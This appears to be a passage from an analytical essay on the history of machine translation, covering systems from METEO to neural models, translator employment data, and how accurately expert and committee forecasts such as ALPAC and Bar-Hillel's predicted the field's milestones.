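*The METEO System* (Thouin 1982) reports that the government's weather translators had about 18,000 words a day to translate, and that about 11,000 of these went to METEO. It translated around 80% of them with no human help, which was half of the section's total output. It rejected any sentence with an unknown word or a construction outside its grammar, and a translator then translated that sentence from scratch. The other sentences went to subscribers without post-editing. Kittredge (1981) called METEO the first system in the world to translate large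 quantities of unedited text and produce translations that normally needed no revision.

The lack of correction is impressive, but it also means that nobody routinely checked the translations. Thouin wanted translators to be able to reread and, where necessary, correct the sentences that METEO had "successfully" translated. In the first three years they had at least studied printouts of its forecasts to find weaknesses, so they did not take the quality purely on trust.

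No translators lost their jobs because of METEO. The government used it to extend the French service across the country with the same staff, and the translators, who had rarely lasted six months in the section, began to stay for years. METEO also met only a small part of the demand for translation. According to Macklovitch (1984), the Canadian Translation Bureau translated 276 million words in 1981–82 with about 1,800 employees. METEO's 3 to 3.5 million words a year were little more than 1% of that.

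### Translation for everyone

The online service CompuServe started selling machine translation to its subscribers in the mid-1990s. They could upload a document and choose between raw output and a post-edited version at ten times the price. *Online and Free! Ten Years of Online Machine Translation* (Gaspari and Hutchins, 2007) reports that raw output accounted for 85% of the requests but only about 60% of the words, because people paid for editing on longer jobs. A quarter of new users gave up after seeing their first translations.

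On 9 December 1997 Systran and the search engine AltaVista launched Babel Fish, which Systran's Yang and Lange (1998) describe as the first widely available free translation service on the internet. It handled 500,000 requests a day by May 1998 and 1.3 million by October 2000. More than half of the early requests were for one or two words, indicating that many people used it as a dictionary, and others entered idioms for fun. In a survey of 390 British freelance translators in the early 2000s, only 3% used online machine translation in their work.

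Google Translate launched in 2006 and by 2012 had more than 200 million monthly users and supported 64 languages, according to Google's *Breaking down the language barrier* (2012). Its author, Franz Och, estimated that the system translated as much in a day as all the world's professional translators did in a year, and therefore did most of the world's translation. He added that "nothing beats a human translator" for nuanced or critical texts. Google (2016) reported over 500 million users and 100 billion words a day. *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026) gives more than a billion monthly users, almost 250 languages and about a trillion words a month. That would be a third of the 2016 volume, so Google has probably changed what it counts. Ordinary users read the output without any human correction.

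### Dates for milestones 1 and 2

Machines reached milestone 1 between 1964 and 1997, depending on who was reading the translations. The 1964 date applies to scientists who read Russian papers in their own field. Anyone who finds Gerrard's doubts about Oak Ridge decisive can use 1976 for the same kind of reader, because the Air Force's page counts are strong evidence. The 1997 date applies to the general public and the major European languages. Babel Fish's traffic alone would be weak evidence, because so much of it was single words and play, but CompuServe's customers had already paid for raw translations of whole documents.

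Milestone 2 was reached in 1977. METEO left a fifth of the words to humans, but it meets the milestone, which concerns publishable output, because its translations were published daily. The success didn't spread easily. By 1982 Thouin thought that METEO's linguistic model had reached a ceiling and that handling rarer sentences would not be worth the effort. By 2005 METEO's successors were translating up to 45,000 words a day, still in weather reports (Langlais, Leplus and colleagues, 2005).

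### Why use and quality come apart

The Air Force working group's report shows how differently people can value the same output. The division's analysts were content with raw translations because much of the material would otherwise not have been translated. The Army and the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which translated foreign media for the intelligence agencies, both relied on human translators. The Army normally needed accurate, readable copy ready for the printer, and the Service required literary quality.

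Conversely, good machine translation can go unused. Suppose, using invented figures, that a machine saves $200 on translating a medicine leaflet but makes dangerous errors in one more leaflet per thousand than a human translator, and that each such error costs $1 million. The expected loss is $1,000 per leaflet, five times the saving, so a sensible publisher would keep the human translator even though the machine did just as well in 999 cases out of 1,000.

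Use also depends on factors other than translation quality. Before the web, someone had to type the Russian text into the computer. Typing was the main cost at Oak Ridge, and the Air Force group thought it more practical to have translators skim documents than to type them in for a rough translation. On the web, the text was already digital. Babel Fish ran on a descendant of the system that the Air Force had used since about 1970, so much of the rapid growth in use after 1997 must have come from cheap access rather than better translation.

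Adoption can lag even in the domain where a machine first succeeded. In the fiscal year 2022–23, Canada's weather service issued about 39,300 alerts and bulletins, averaging 55 words each. A dedicated team still translated the free-form text 45 years after METEO went into service, according to a Government of Canada request for information. The translators had to return 90% of the most urgent jobs within two minutes, and a mistake in a storm warning could be serious.

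### Jobs and pay

If MT replaced translators as soon as it became good, employment figures would date the higher milestones. They do so badly. The US figures below come from two editions of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*, a guide to the occupation, and from reports on other editions by the trade publication Slator:

| Year | Jobs | Official projection | Median pay | Above the median for all workers |
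|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 58,400 | 83,000 in 2020 | $43,300 | 28% |
| 2016 | 68,200 | 80,300 in 2026 | $46,120 | 25% |
| 2023 | 78,300 | | $57,090 | |
| 2025 | 73,900 | 75,400 in 2035 | $60,170 | 18% |

There were 27% more jobs in 2025 than in 2010, although machine translation improved enormously in between. But growth fell short of the projections. The 2023 count, which Slator reported, was below the level projected for 2020, and in 2025 employment was falling and 6,400 short of the projection for 2026. The fall since 2023 seems to have been almost entirely among the self-employed, whose share of the jobs went from 32% to 28%. Those shares imply about 53,200 employees in both 2023 and 2025.

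These figures have serious gaps. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts interpreters together with translators, so rising demand for sign-language or hospital interpreters could hide a collapse in written translation. The pay data leave out the self-employed, who are probably the most exposed. *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a 2026 Financial Times newsletter, reports that typical translators' wages have fallen below the average for the whole economy, yet the official median for translators is still above the median for all workers. Both can be true because a few very high earners pull up an average. The newsletter also reports that employed translators' share of all US employment is almost 20% below its peak.

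Totals like these can't separate the effect of MT from everything else that changed. Three studies try to do so with comparison groups.

Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google Translate became available as an app. Translator employment did worse where Google Translate was more widely used. Because places with many users may differ in other ways, such as immigration, the researchers also used placebo tests and an instrumental variable (a factor that should affect employment only through the use of Google Translate). An article about the study for Convoco, a discussion forum, puts the loss at about 28,000 jobs that would otherwise have been created between 2010 and 2023.

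That number may be too high, though the evidence that MT reduced the number of jobs is more convincing. Added to the official count for 2023, the number implies about 106,000 jobs without MT, whereas the bureau's optimistic growth rate from 2010 would have led to only about 92,000. The study may count translators differently, which would explain some of the gap. Comparing places is also difficult because translators can have clients elsewhere. If a translator in Ohio loses a client in Texas, the local figures will record the loss in the wrong place.

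*AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, uses Google's switch to neural machine translation in 2016–17 as a natural experiment. It finds that transactions for human translation on a large online labour market fell after the switch, both in total and per translator. The design is attractive because the date of the switch had nothing to do with the fortunes of individual freelancers. But a count of transactions on one platform cannot show whether translators found work elsewhere.

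*AI and Jobs* (2023) applies a similar design to the release of ChatGPT. It matches translators on an online platform with comparable freelancers in construction design, 2,276 workers in all, and subtracts the change in the designers' work from the change in the translators'. The translators accepted 9.0% fewer translation jobs than they would have if their work had changed as the designers' did. This is the effect of ChatGPT only if the two groups' work would otherwise have changed in the same way, and it covers a short period. The *Financial Times* newsletter cites a much larger fall, almost 50% in two years, in new translation projects advertised on major online marketplaces. That figure has no comparison group, so it includes any general slump in online freelancing.

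Surveys and interviews show how MT has changed translators' work. In the European Language Industry Survey of 2022, as reported in Slator's *European Translation Survey 2022*, slightly more than 70% of independent translators used MT, half of them only occasionally. In the same survey, 41% saw better MT as a threat and 35% saw it as an opportunity. Many agencies now send freelancers machine output to post-edit at a lower rate. A Czech subtitler told the *Financial Times* that one agency had cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video, so he would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same per hour. Another translator reported cuts of about half. These are individual cases, so they can't establish the average cut.

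The wider evidence on pay is patchy. *Working Conditions of Audiovisual Translators in Europe*, by Nikolić, Tonković and Díaz Cintas, reports a mid-2022 survey of 1,966 film and television translators, which found persistent insecurity despite high levels of education. The survey did not isolate the effect of MT and ended before ChatGPT appeared. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025), a review, describes post-editing as increasingly common, unpopular and often badly paid on translation platforms. It also cites continued demand for excellent translators at the expensive end of the market, so an average rate would hide the difference between the two groups.

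### Scoring capability and replacement separately

Someone who predicted in 2010 that machines would translate ordinary text as well as an untrained bilingual by 2025 would have been right. If they had also predicted that few people would by then earn a living as translators, they would have been wrong about that, since the United States had more translators and interpreters than before. A sceptic who predicted steady employment because machines would never translate well would have been roughly right about jobs, but for a false reason.

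Whether machines have replaced translators also depends on how replacement is measured. By Och's estimate, machines did more than half of all translation, measured in words, by 2012, while the number of translators was still growing. Translation jobs in the United States began to decline more than a decade later, and translators' relative pay was already falling by 2016. A forecast that "machines will replace translators" can therefore be early, late or correct depending on which measure the forecaster meant. Where the wording doesn't make that clear, only the claim about capability can be scored.

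Employment forecasts also depend on demand. The bureau based its projection of 42% growth on immigration and international ties, and an error about those would not show that it had misjudged MT. It is fairest to score claims about capability against the quality tests and the dates above, and claims about jobs or pay against labour statistics, even when both occur in the same sentence.

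## Predictions by individual experts and official committees

In July 1949 Warren Weaver sent about 30 acquaintances a memorandum on translation by computer, *Translation* (Weaver 1949). Hutchins (1999), in *Warren Weaver Memorandum, July 1949*, calls it probably the most influential publication of the field's early days. Weaver gave no date for his prediction, so its error in years cannot be measured. Two years earlier he had told the mathematician Norbert Wiener that a translating computer would be worthwhile even if it handled only scientific material and the result was "inelegant (but intelligible)". That is milestone 1 (a usable gist) for expert readers, which machines reached between 1964 and 1976. Weaver thought machines could almost surely translate with some stated percentage of errors, but almost surely not perfectly, and he had little hope for literature.

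### Weaver's reasons

Weaver's first argument was about context. Someone who reads a text through a hole one word wide can't tell whether *fast* means rapid or motionless. If the hole also shows N words on each side, the meaning becomes clear once N is large enough. Weaver saw that a dictionary of whole phrases would not work. By his count, a vocabulary of 2,000 words gives four million two-word combinations and 32 quadrillion five-word combinations, and even N = 2 means looking at five words at a time. He hoped for a more practical way to use the context and wanted statistical studies to find out how large N had to be.

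Weaver also cited a theorem that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proved in 1943. It implies that a machine with the right kind of feedback loops can deduce anything that follows from a finite set of premises. He concluded that the problem was "at least formally solvable" insofar as written language is logical. This is the weakest of his arguments as a forecast, because a proof that some machine could do a task does not show how big the machine must be or when anyone will work out the program.

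Weaver's best-known argument came from wartime code-breaking. A mathematician had enciphered a Turkish message of about 100 words, and by the next day a colleague had recovered it without knowing Turkish or even that the message was in Turkish. Weaver guessed that the colleague had used letter statistics that hold roughly for all languages, so he was tempted to treat a Chinese book as an English book in "Chinese code". The story is weak evidence for this, because the colleague recovered a Turkish text that he still could not read. IBM's researchers made the analogy work around 1990, but they had tens of thousands of sentences that people had already translated, a help that code-breakers rarely get.

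Weaver foresaw the statistical method but put more hope in a structure common to all languages. He compared speakers of different languages to people in closed towers who shout to one another but could talk easily in a shared basement. He thought finding this common structure would take "a presumably tremendous amount of work" on the logic of languages.

Weaver had failed to persuade Wiener, who replied in 1947 that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague for a mechanical scheme and that mechanizing language seemed "very premature". This greatly discouraged Weaver, who thought Wiener was the ideal person to develop the idea. Wiener's judgment that it was premature held for at least 17 years. In January 1951, Loomis summarized for Weaver what others were doing, in *Mechanical Translation* (Loomis, 1951). The most active person on the list, Harry Huskey of the National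 Bureau of Standards, was interested in running pilot tests.

### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences, spelled in Latin letters, into an IBM 701 computer while reporters watched. The machine printed English versions within seconds. The program had six rules and about 250 vocabulary items, counting stems and endings separately. According to Hutchins, it handled a little over 60 prepared sentences. Most, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical method from potatoes", concerned organic chemistry, and about 20 concerned law, politics, mathematics and other subjects. The 701 rented for $15,000 a month and could do 2,000 multiplications a second.

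The rules relied on numbered codes. For example, the program split the Russian word *ugla* into a stem, *ugl-*, and an ending, *-a*. The dictionary listed *coal* and *angle* for the stem, with a code that made the program check the next item. That item had a code meaning "take the second word", so the program chose *angle*. Another code for the ending made the program check the item before it, choose *of* and reverse the order of the two English words. This produced *of angle*, part of the sentence "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius".

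The program could check only neighbouring items, and no Russian item had more than two English equivalents. The sentences contained no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses. With a larger dictionary, the program could have translated more chemistry sentences of the same patterns. The other sentences, which impressed the journalists most, depended on dictionary entries and codes that the linguist Paul Garvin had designed for this demonstration. The translations were genuine, but they gave almost no evidence of how well the method would work on text that had not been chosen for it.

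### Three forecasts of 1954

Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, made a limited and hedged prediction that "five, perhaps three, years hence" electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact".

Hurd, his counterpart at IBM, made a forecast about hardware. The developers thought the 701 was "overdesigned" for translation, with too many functions meant for physics and astronomy. In newspaper reports that Hutchins collected, Hurd said that IBM would design a special translating machine and that it should be ready in three to five years. The Georgetown linguists believed they could finish their part of the work by then.

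The claim that experts promised to solve translation within five years also has a source in the press of the time. The *Christian Science Monitor* reported, without quoting anyone, that IBM and Georgetown expected a number of "brains" to be translating all languages "with equal aplomb and dispatch" within a few years.

The table scores these versions, taking 1959 as the predicted year in each case.

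| Version of the forecast | Closest milestone | Reached | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dostert, read generously: a usable gist for specialists | 1, expert readers | 1964–1976 | +5 to +17 |
| Dostert, read naturally: good output in some fields | 2 | 1977 | +18 |
| *Christian Science Monitor*: all languages with equal ease | 3 | 2016–2024 | +57 to +65 |
| Later legend: translation "solved" | 4 | 2025 or later | at least +66 |

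An error of 18 years is bad for a five-year forecast, but it is far smaller than the error of the legend. The error could be larger than 18 years, because Dostert had spoken of several languages and METEO, the weather system that reached milestone 2, translated only from English into French. Dostert also lacked the money to start. Georgetown received no official support until June 1956, when the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) paid for a grant through the National Science Foundation, apparently because Soviet researchers had become interested. Counting the five years from that grant would reduce the error by two or three years. Within months of the grant, the Georgetown group decided not to continue with the approach used in the demonstration, so the forecast had lost its supporting evidence before the five years were up.

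Hurd's forecast was much more accurate. The US Air Force put a special IBM translating machine into full operation in February 1964, so he was at most five years too early. The machine still didn't translate well. IBM knew how to build the machine Hurd had forecast, but the linguists' part of the work depended on discoveries that nobody had made.

### The ALPAC report

By the early 1960s the American agencies that funded MT were losing faith in it. In April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories, to advise the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation. Hutchins notes in *ALPAC* (1996) that two members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on MT and become disillusioned with it. The others were linguists, a psychologist and an AI researcher.

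In *Language and Machines* (1966), a National Academy of Sciences committee judged MT mainly as a practical investment, by whether it would soon cut costs, improve performance or meet a need. The report therefore begins with the demand for translation, and the committee found no shortage of translators. One government translation service had about 4,000 translators under contract and used some 300 of them in an average month. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 people registered for translation work and no requests for a full-time translator. In a sample of physics papers, 76% were in English, and a scientist could learn to read Russian in his own field in 200 hours or less. The government spent about $13 million a year on translation and had spent some $20 million over ten years on MT and related research.

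On cost, the committee worked out when raw machine output would be cheaper than human translation, allowing for the time that readers lost on it. Per 1,000 Russian words, its equation was:

saving = human cost − machine cost − (hourly pay × readers × extra reading time in hours)

Human translation cost $21.60 and machine translation $7.63, of which $4.09 was for typing in the Russian. Machine translation was therefore $13.97 cheaper to produce, but each reader needed an extra 0.08 hours to read it, which added 80 cents at the readers' pay of $10 an hour. It saved $13.17 with one reader and lost money with 18 or more. One agency normally made 175 copies of a translation, and if each copy had one reader, the loss would be about $126.

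This calculation depends on questionable assumptions. The 0.08 hours is based on an experiment by the committee member John B. Carroll, in which raw output took twice as long to read. In another study that the committee cited, readers of raw output were only 21% slower. With that figure, the machine would have been cheaper for documents with up to about 65 to 85 readers, depending on how one interprets "slower". The committee also assumed that every copy had a reader who finished it, although it worried elsewhere about translations that nobody reads. On the other hand, the equation leaves out the cost of misunderstanding. In the study that found the 21% delay, comprehension of physics texts was 29% lower with raw output than with human translations.

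Carroll's experiment provided the main evidence on quality. Eighteen Harvard students without Russian and 18 people who could read scientific Russian each rated 144 sentences from three human and three machine translations of passages from a Russian book on machines and thought. On a nine-point scale of intelligibility, the students gave the human translations average scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that the general idea was clear only after considerable study. Samples elsewhere in the ALPAC report show why the machine translations were hard to understand. In an article on space biology, the Air Force system translated the cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics".

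The committee concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It could not rule out MT arriving suddenly, but thought this very unlikely. Victor Yngve, who led MT research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, largely agreed about the present. He wrote to Pierce that fully automatic translation would be feasible some day, but that it was "anybody's guess" how soon. Like the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel before him, he thought that a machine would have to understand a text to translate it well. He expected rapid advances in computers to make machine translation economical if it proved possible at all.

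ALPAC recommended funding computational linguistics and practical improvements to human translation, including computer aids, though people often remember it as having called for an end to research on language and computers. It wanted the government to support computational linguistics as a science, without expecting better translations soon. Pierce later suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year for this. Computer aids had already helped at a West German military translation agency, where translators with ordinary reference books took 66% longer on average than those with a computer-made glossary for the text they were translating.

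### What ALPAC got right

If "immediate" means about five years, ALPAC was right about milestones 2, 3 and 4. The first of these, publishable output in a narrow domain, came 11 years after its report, with Canadian weather bulletins, a kind of text the committee had not considered. The committee was also right about computer aids for translators, as Hutchins acknowledges.

The committee's verdict on milestone 1 was doubtful even in 1966. The committee knew of only two attempts to give analysts unedited machine translations, and wrote that neither had satisfied them. But Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that 16 to 20 scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had used unedited translations regularly for two years. An official said they were satisfied, "although no one is raving about the grammatical beauty". Unedited output was no cheaper than human translation at Oak Ridge, but it was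 much faster. The committee had asked whether machines could replace human translators, who were already in adequate supply, while the Oak Ridge scientists mostly wanted translations quickly.

R. Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, complained that ALPAC had not studied such users closely enough. He told Nelson that "freely usable" MT would be available in four or five years, perhaps sooner. If he meant a gist for expert readers, the Oak Ridge scientists already had it, and he was mostly describing his own group's system. If that milestone is dated more strictly, to 1976, he was four years too optimistic. If he meant MT that the general public could use, he was 25 years too optimistic. Whether ALPAC or Macdonald was the better forecaster in 1967 therefore depends on which readers the translations were for.

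Hutchins has three main criticisms of ALPAC. The committee considered only American officials and scientists who needed Russian texts, so it overlooked commerce and other languages. It printed sentences from the 1954 demonstration next to the output of four later systems and remarked that the 1954 sentences were more readable. The comparison was unfair because the demonstration had handled only sentences chosen for it, and two of the later systems were still experimental. Finally, Hutchins thinks American MT research had cost closer to $12 or $13 million than $20 million, because the larger figure included conferences, a British group, general linguistics and probably a lot of computer equipment.

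ALPAC has a reasonable defence against each of these criticisms. Three American agencies had asked for advice about their own translation spending, most of which went on Russian. The committee described the sentences of 1954 as "simple, or selected", and used them to explain why the early results had misled people. It gave $20 million as the cost of MT "and closely related subjects", and even $12 million was nearly a year's government spending on translation. The criticism that it neglected existing users seems to me stronger than these.

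### How long the verdict lasted

ALPAC was only one cause of the decline in American MT research. Georgetown's funding had already stopped in 1963, Harvard's project had ended in 1964, and a few other projects continued into the 1970s. But the report gave officials and other scientists a reason to ignore the field long after the report's evidence was out of date. According to The Scientist's *Machine Translation Resurrected*, the National Science Foundation took no further interest in MT until 1985. Slocum recalls in *Later Years* that when the University of Texas hired him to direct its MT project in 1979, he was highly trained in the computer processing of language but knew almost nothing about MT, which he later blamed on ALPAC. When he was hired, METEO had been translating weather bulletins every day for nearly two years.

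ALPAC had measured the output of 1964 and 1965, at the prices of the time, for one pair of languages. Its equation favours machine translation when a document has only one reader, which became common once ordinary people wanted to read foreign web pages. Those pages were already digital, which removed the largest part of the cost of machine translation. With these new inputs, ALPAC's own arithmetic gives a different answer.

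*When is the next ALPAC report due?* (King, 1984) introduced a conference panel on whether MT was heading for another such verdict. Some people saw strong parallels with the years before 1966 and expected MT to fail again. Others were cautiously optimistic because linguistics and computers had advanced, and because researchers and sponsors had more realistic expectations. King attributed the revival of research partly to commercial systems, some descended from the system ALPAC had condemned, and above all to a growing need for translation. That need was a good reason to fund MT, but it did not make success more likely.

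### Official plans in Japan and Europe

Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year government programme of advanced computing that began in 1982, included machine translation among its intended applications. The planners wanted a system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy, with people handling the remaining 10%. The programme ended without delivering such a system.

The Japanese target is a better forecast than most because it included numbers and an approximate date, but "accuracy" is ambiguous. If it meant the share of sentences with no serious mistake, a page of 20 sentences would contain two bad ones on average. That may be acceptable to someone who wants the gist of a report but not to a publisher. For general text, the target seems closest to milestone 3 (the level of an untrained bilingual), which would make it 24 to 32 years too optimistic. If the target is read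 more leniently, as a usable gist for the public, the error is only about five years.

The European Community approved its own programme, Eurotra, in 1982 to build a prototype that could translate between all its official languages. There were seven at the time, which meant 42 directions of translation, and nine after Spain and Portugal joined, which meant 72. Eurotra supported a great deal of research but ended in the early 1990s without a working system for the Community's translators.

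Eurotra is hard to score more exactly because the programme avoided fixing a test in advance. Church and Hovy (1991), in *Good Applications for Crummy Machine Translation*, report that it deliberately put off discussing evaluation as long as possible. A management committee was to settle the procedures towards the end of each phase. This let the researchers explore, but no result could clearly count as a failure until after the money was spent.

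A target in a funding plan differs somewhat from a forecast. An agency may choose an ambitious goal because it expects useful by-products, and its officials may not believe the date themselves. But other people use such dates as evidence of what experts expect, and in these two cases the dates would have misled them.

Church and Hovy were more cautious and thought that developers should pick tasks for which poor translation was good enough rather than compete with professionals. They advised against extensive post-editing because trials had shown it to be slow and unpopular. In a Canadian trial of a commercial system called Weidner, human translation was almost twice as fast as the full machine process. Human translation was still 5% faster when the evaluators left out computer time, dictionary updates and typing. Vendors had claimed that customers could at least double their translators'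 output. Church and Hovy described the systems of 1991 accurately, but post-editing later became common as the systems improved.

### Judgements of new methods

Experts also made predictions when they decided which methods were worth pursuing. In 1988 a reviewer for COLING, a computational linguistics conference, assessed the IBM group's first paper on statistical translation. Frederick Jelinek, who led the group, later published the review. The reviewer granted that Weaver had proposed a statistical approach in 1949, but wrote that everyone had recognised it as a mistake by 1950 and that relying on the crude power of computers was not science. The conference accepted the paper anyway, and by the mid-2000s Google was building its translation service on the statistical method.

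The reviewer may have been right about 1950, but the verdict no longer applied by 1988, when computing power and digital text were less scarce. One review is weak evidence that specialists judge new methods badly, especially since this one became famous for being wrong and correct rejections of hopeless ideas don't get that attention.

In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le of Google reported that a neural system had scored 34.8 on BLEU, the word-overlap score, for English to French, compared with 33.3 for a standard statistical system. They expected further work to bring larger gains because they had done little to optimise the system. Later work did bring larger gains, and Google switched its public service to neural translation in 2016.

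Christopher Manning of Stanford, whose group worked on MT among other language problems, was less sure. In a late 2015 column in *Computational Linguistics*, he observed that neural networks had greatly reduced errors in speech and image recognition but had brought only modest gains in language, and he thought this could easily remain the case. He welcomed the new methods and gave no probability, so the column was more a caution than a failed forecast. But within a year, Google's neural system had closed most of the gap between the company's old system and human translators in some language pairs.

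Like Dostert, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le reasoned from one early success. Their evidence was much better, because they had tested their system on a public set of news sentences that they had not chosen, and had compared it with a rival system on the same sentences. Anyone could check whether the method worked on ordinary text, which nobody outside the project could have done in 1954.

### Whether it helped to be close to the work

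Dostert was as close to the 1954 project as anyone, and he was much too optimistic. He had a reason to be optimistic because he wanted to attract funds, which the demonstration eventually did. Other MT groups were equally close to the problem but had nothing to gain from the publicity, and they reacted with disdain. They disliked seeing research announced through newspapers and were years away from showing results of their own. They gave no date to compare with Dostert's, but their reaction suggests that his error came more from his position than from general enthusiasm among specialists.

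Garvin's opinion also changed with experience. He had designed the linguistic rules used in 1954, but about a decade later he told ALPAC that he would not advise his employer, the computer company Bunker-Ramo, to offer MT even with post-editing. Yngve, who had also been close to the work for years, declined to give a date.

People close to a system knew things that outsiders missed. Macdonald knew that scientists were reading raw output, and ALPAC gave this too little weight. Thouin, who had worked with METEO, knew in 1982 that its grammar was close to its limit. Church and Hovy report that METEO's success rate still rose from 80% to 97%, largely because communication lines improved. Transmission noise had been garbling the bulletins before METEO could translate them.

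The record is too small and selective to give a reliable error rate for experts. But most of the good judgements were about systems that already existed or machines that a company knew how to build. Specialists did worse when the answer depended on a new or undiscovered method. Knowing how badly the rule-based systems of 1965 worked did not help anyone foresee the statistical systems of 1990, and experience with statistical systems was a poor guide to what neural networks would do by 2016.

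## Predictions from breaking translation into its parts

In June 1952 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on machine translation. Seven years later, after visiting almost every American research group, he decided that the field's main goal, fully automatic translation as good as an experienced human translator's, was impossible. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) called it unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether".

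Bar-Hillel's argument is a clear case of task decomposition, which means forecasting from a list of the abilities a task needs. It appears in a short appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), and depends on the sentence "The box was in the pen." The sentence comes from a children's story in which Little John is looking for his toy box and is very happy when he finally finds it.

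### The argument step by step

Bar-Hillel assumed for simplicity that *pen* has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. He then reasoned as follows.

1. A translator has to choose between the two meanings. Leaving the ambiguity in place, as Kevin Knight later did with the Grand Canyon sentence, would work only if the other language had one word for both things, which Bar-Hillel thought extremely unlikely.
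2. The neighbouring words do not settle the choice. Readers settle it because they know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. A program that went by the neighbouring words alone would treat "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" alike, and would get the second one wrong.
3. Knowledge of this kind has no limit. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer such facts when they need them and don't store them.
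4. Nobody can put this knowledge into a machine. The machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". It would also have to draw the inferences a person would draw in the same situation, and nobody had made a serious proposal for that.
5. Such sentences turn up at least sometimes in real texts. A system that claims the quality of a qualified translator therefore needs a human post-editor, and so it isn't fully automatic.

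Bar-Hillel's point about neighbouring words was a reply to Weaver, who had argued that the meaning of any word becomes clear if one can see enough of the text around it. Bar-Hillel accepted this only for intelligent readers.

Bar-Hillel took his point about machines further in a discussion of a paper by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. He asked how a machine, even if it somehow had countless millions of facts in its memory, would pick out the few that mattered for the conclusion it had to reach. *Foundations of scientific research (Foundations of Research Activities)* (2012) reproduces his remarks.

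Bar-Hillel's confidence varied from page to page. In the 1960 appendix he ruled out success "for the foreseeable future", but he also claimed that no "existing or imaginable" program could work out what *pen* means in the story. He admitted that a whole scientific article might contain no sentence of this kind. Two years later he was more pessimistic, writing that the quality of machine translation would "never approach" that of qualified translators, even on scientific and technical texts (Bar-Hillel, 1962).

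### Where the argument failed

Bar-Hillel's argument failed at the step about putting the knowledge into a machine. He imagined people doing this fact by fact, and he was right that they could not. *Learning Probabilistic Models of Word Sense Disambiguation* (2007) concedes this but adds that methods that learn from large amounts of ordinary text are a workable alternative. A network that has learned to predict words from billions of sentences has been trained on text about boxes in cupboards, children in playpens and ink in pens. Nobody entered the fact that toy boxes are larger than fountain pens, but the network assigns a higher probability to a translation that puts the box in the playpen. It also takes word order into account, so it processes the two inkstand sentences differently.

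Bar-Hillel came close to seeing this. In his survey of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's research group, he predicted that its ambitions would lead it to study learning machines, and he did not believe that machines unable to learn would ever translate consistently well. If he had included that condition in his main argument, the argument would have been an excellent forecast. Instead he called it almost a full demonstration that the goal was unattainable. He also warned the field against expecting much from statistics, by which he meant printing the most frequent translation of each ambiguous word. That method would translate *pen* the same way every time.

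The last step has a separate weakness. Bar-Hillel set the standard at the average qualified translator, noted that such people make mistakes too, and said he was comparing averages only. A machine could meet that standard while getting every *pen* wrong, if it made fewer mistakes elsewhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that one sentence in 200 depends on knowledge of this kind and that a machine gets half of them wrong. That is one error in 400 sentences, and a tired human could easily make more errors of other kinds. Bar-Hillel wrote that he had no idea how common such sentences are, although his conclusion depended on it.

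### Ambiguous words and pronouns today

For sixty years the example fairly described what machines could not do. *The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first appeared in 2020) used 600 pairs of Chinese sentences written by linguists. The two sentences in a pair share an ambiguous word or structure but need different readings. For example, a phrase that reads word for word as "repair table's leg" means mending the leg, while "repair table's hammer" means a hammer for mending tables. A system passed an item if it gave the correct English translation a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

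The better of two neural systems, trained on nine million sentence pairs, was 60.1% accurate. In 69% of the test pairs it chose the same reading for both sentences, which guarantees one right and one wrong. These figures imply that it got both sentences right in only about a quarter of the test pairs. But its accuracy was still rising as the researchers added training text.

Translation of ambiguous words improved quickly with large language models. *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (2026) summarises two earlier studies of sentences containing highly ambiguous words. Campolungo and colleagues found in 2022 that conventional neural systems failed on 40% to 50% of these sentences, and Iyer and colleagues found in 2023 that very large language models were right most of the time.

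By 2025 ambiguous words had become one of the easier problems. In *Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025*, Manakhimova, Kulinovskaya and colleagues (2025) gave ten leading systems from that year's WMT competition 465 difficult items in 13 categories. Lexical ambiguity had the highest pass rate, 97.0%, and eight of the ten systems made no mistakes in it. The category has only ten items, so the figure means three failures in 100 translations. This is weak evidence for an exact rate but enough to show that the systems were not guessing.

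Pronouns pose a similar problem. In French, the second "it" in "It feels great to finally see it" becomes *la* if the speaker called the river a *rivière* and *le* if they called it a *fleuve*. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025) asked systems to choose between two such translations. GPT-4o, an old model by then, was right 97% of the time when told to reason step by step. A neural system built only for translation scored 64%, and the test creators' own 2018 system scored 72%.

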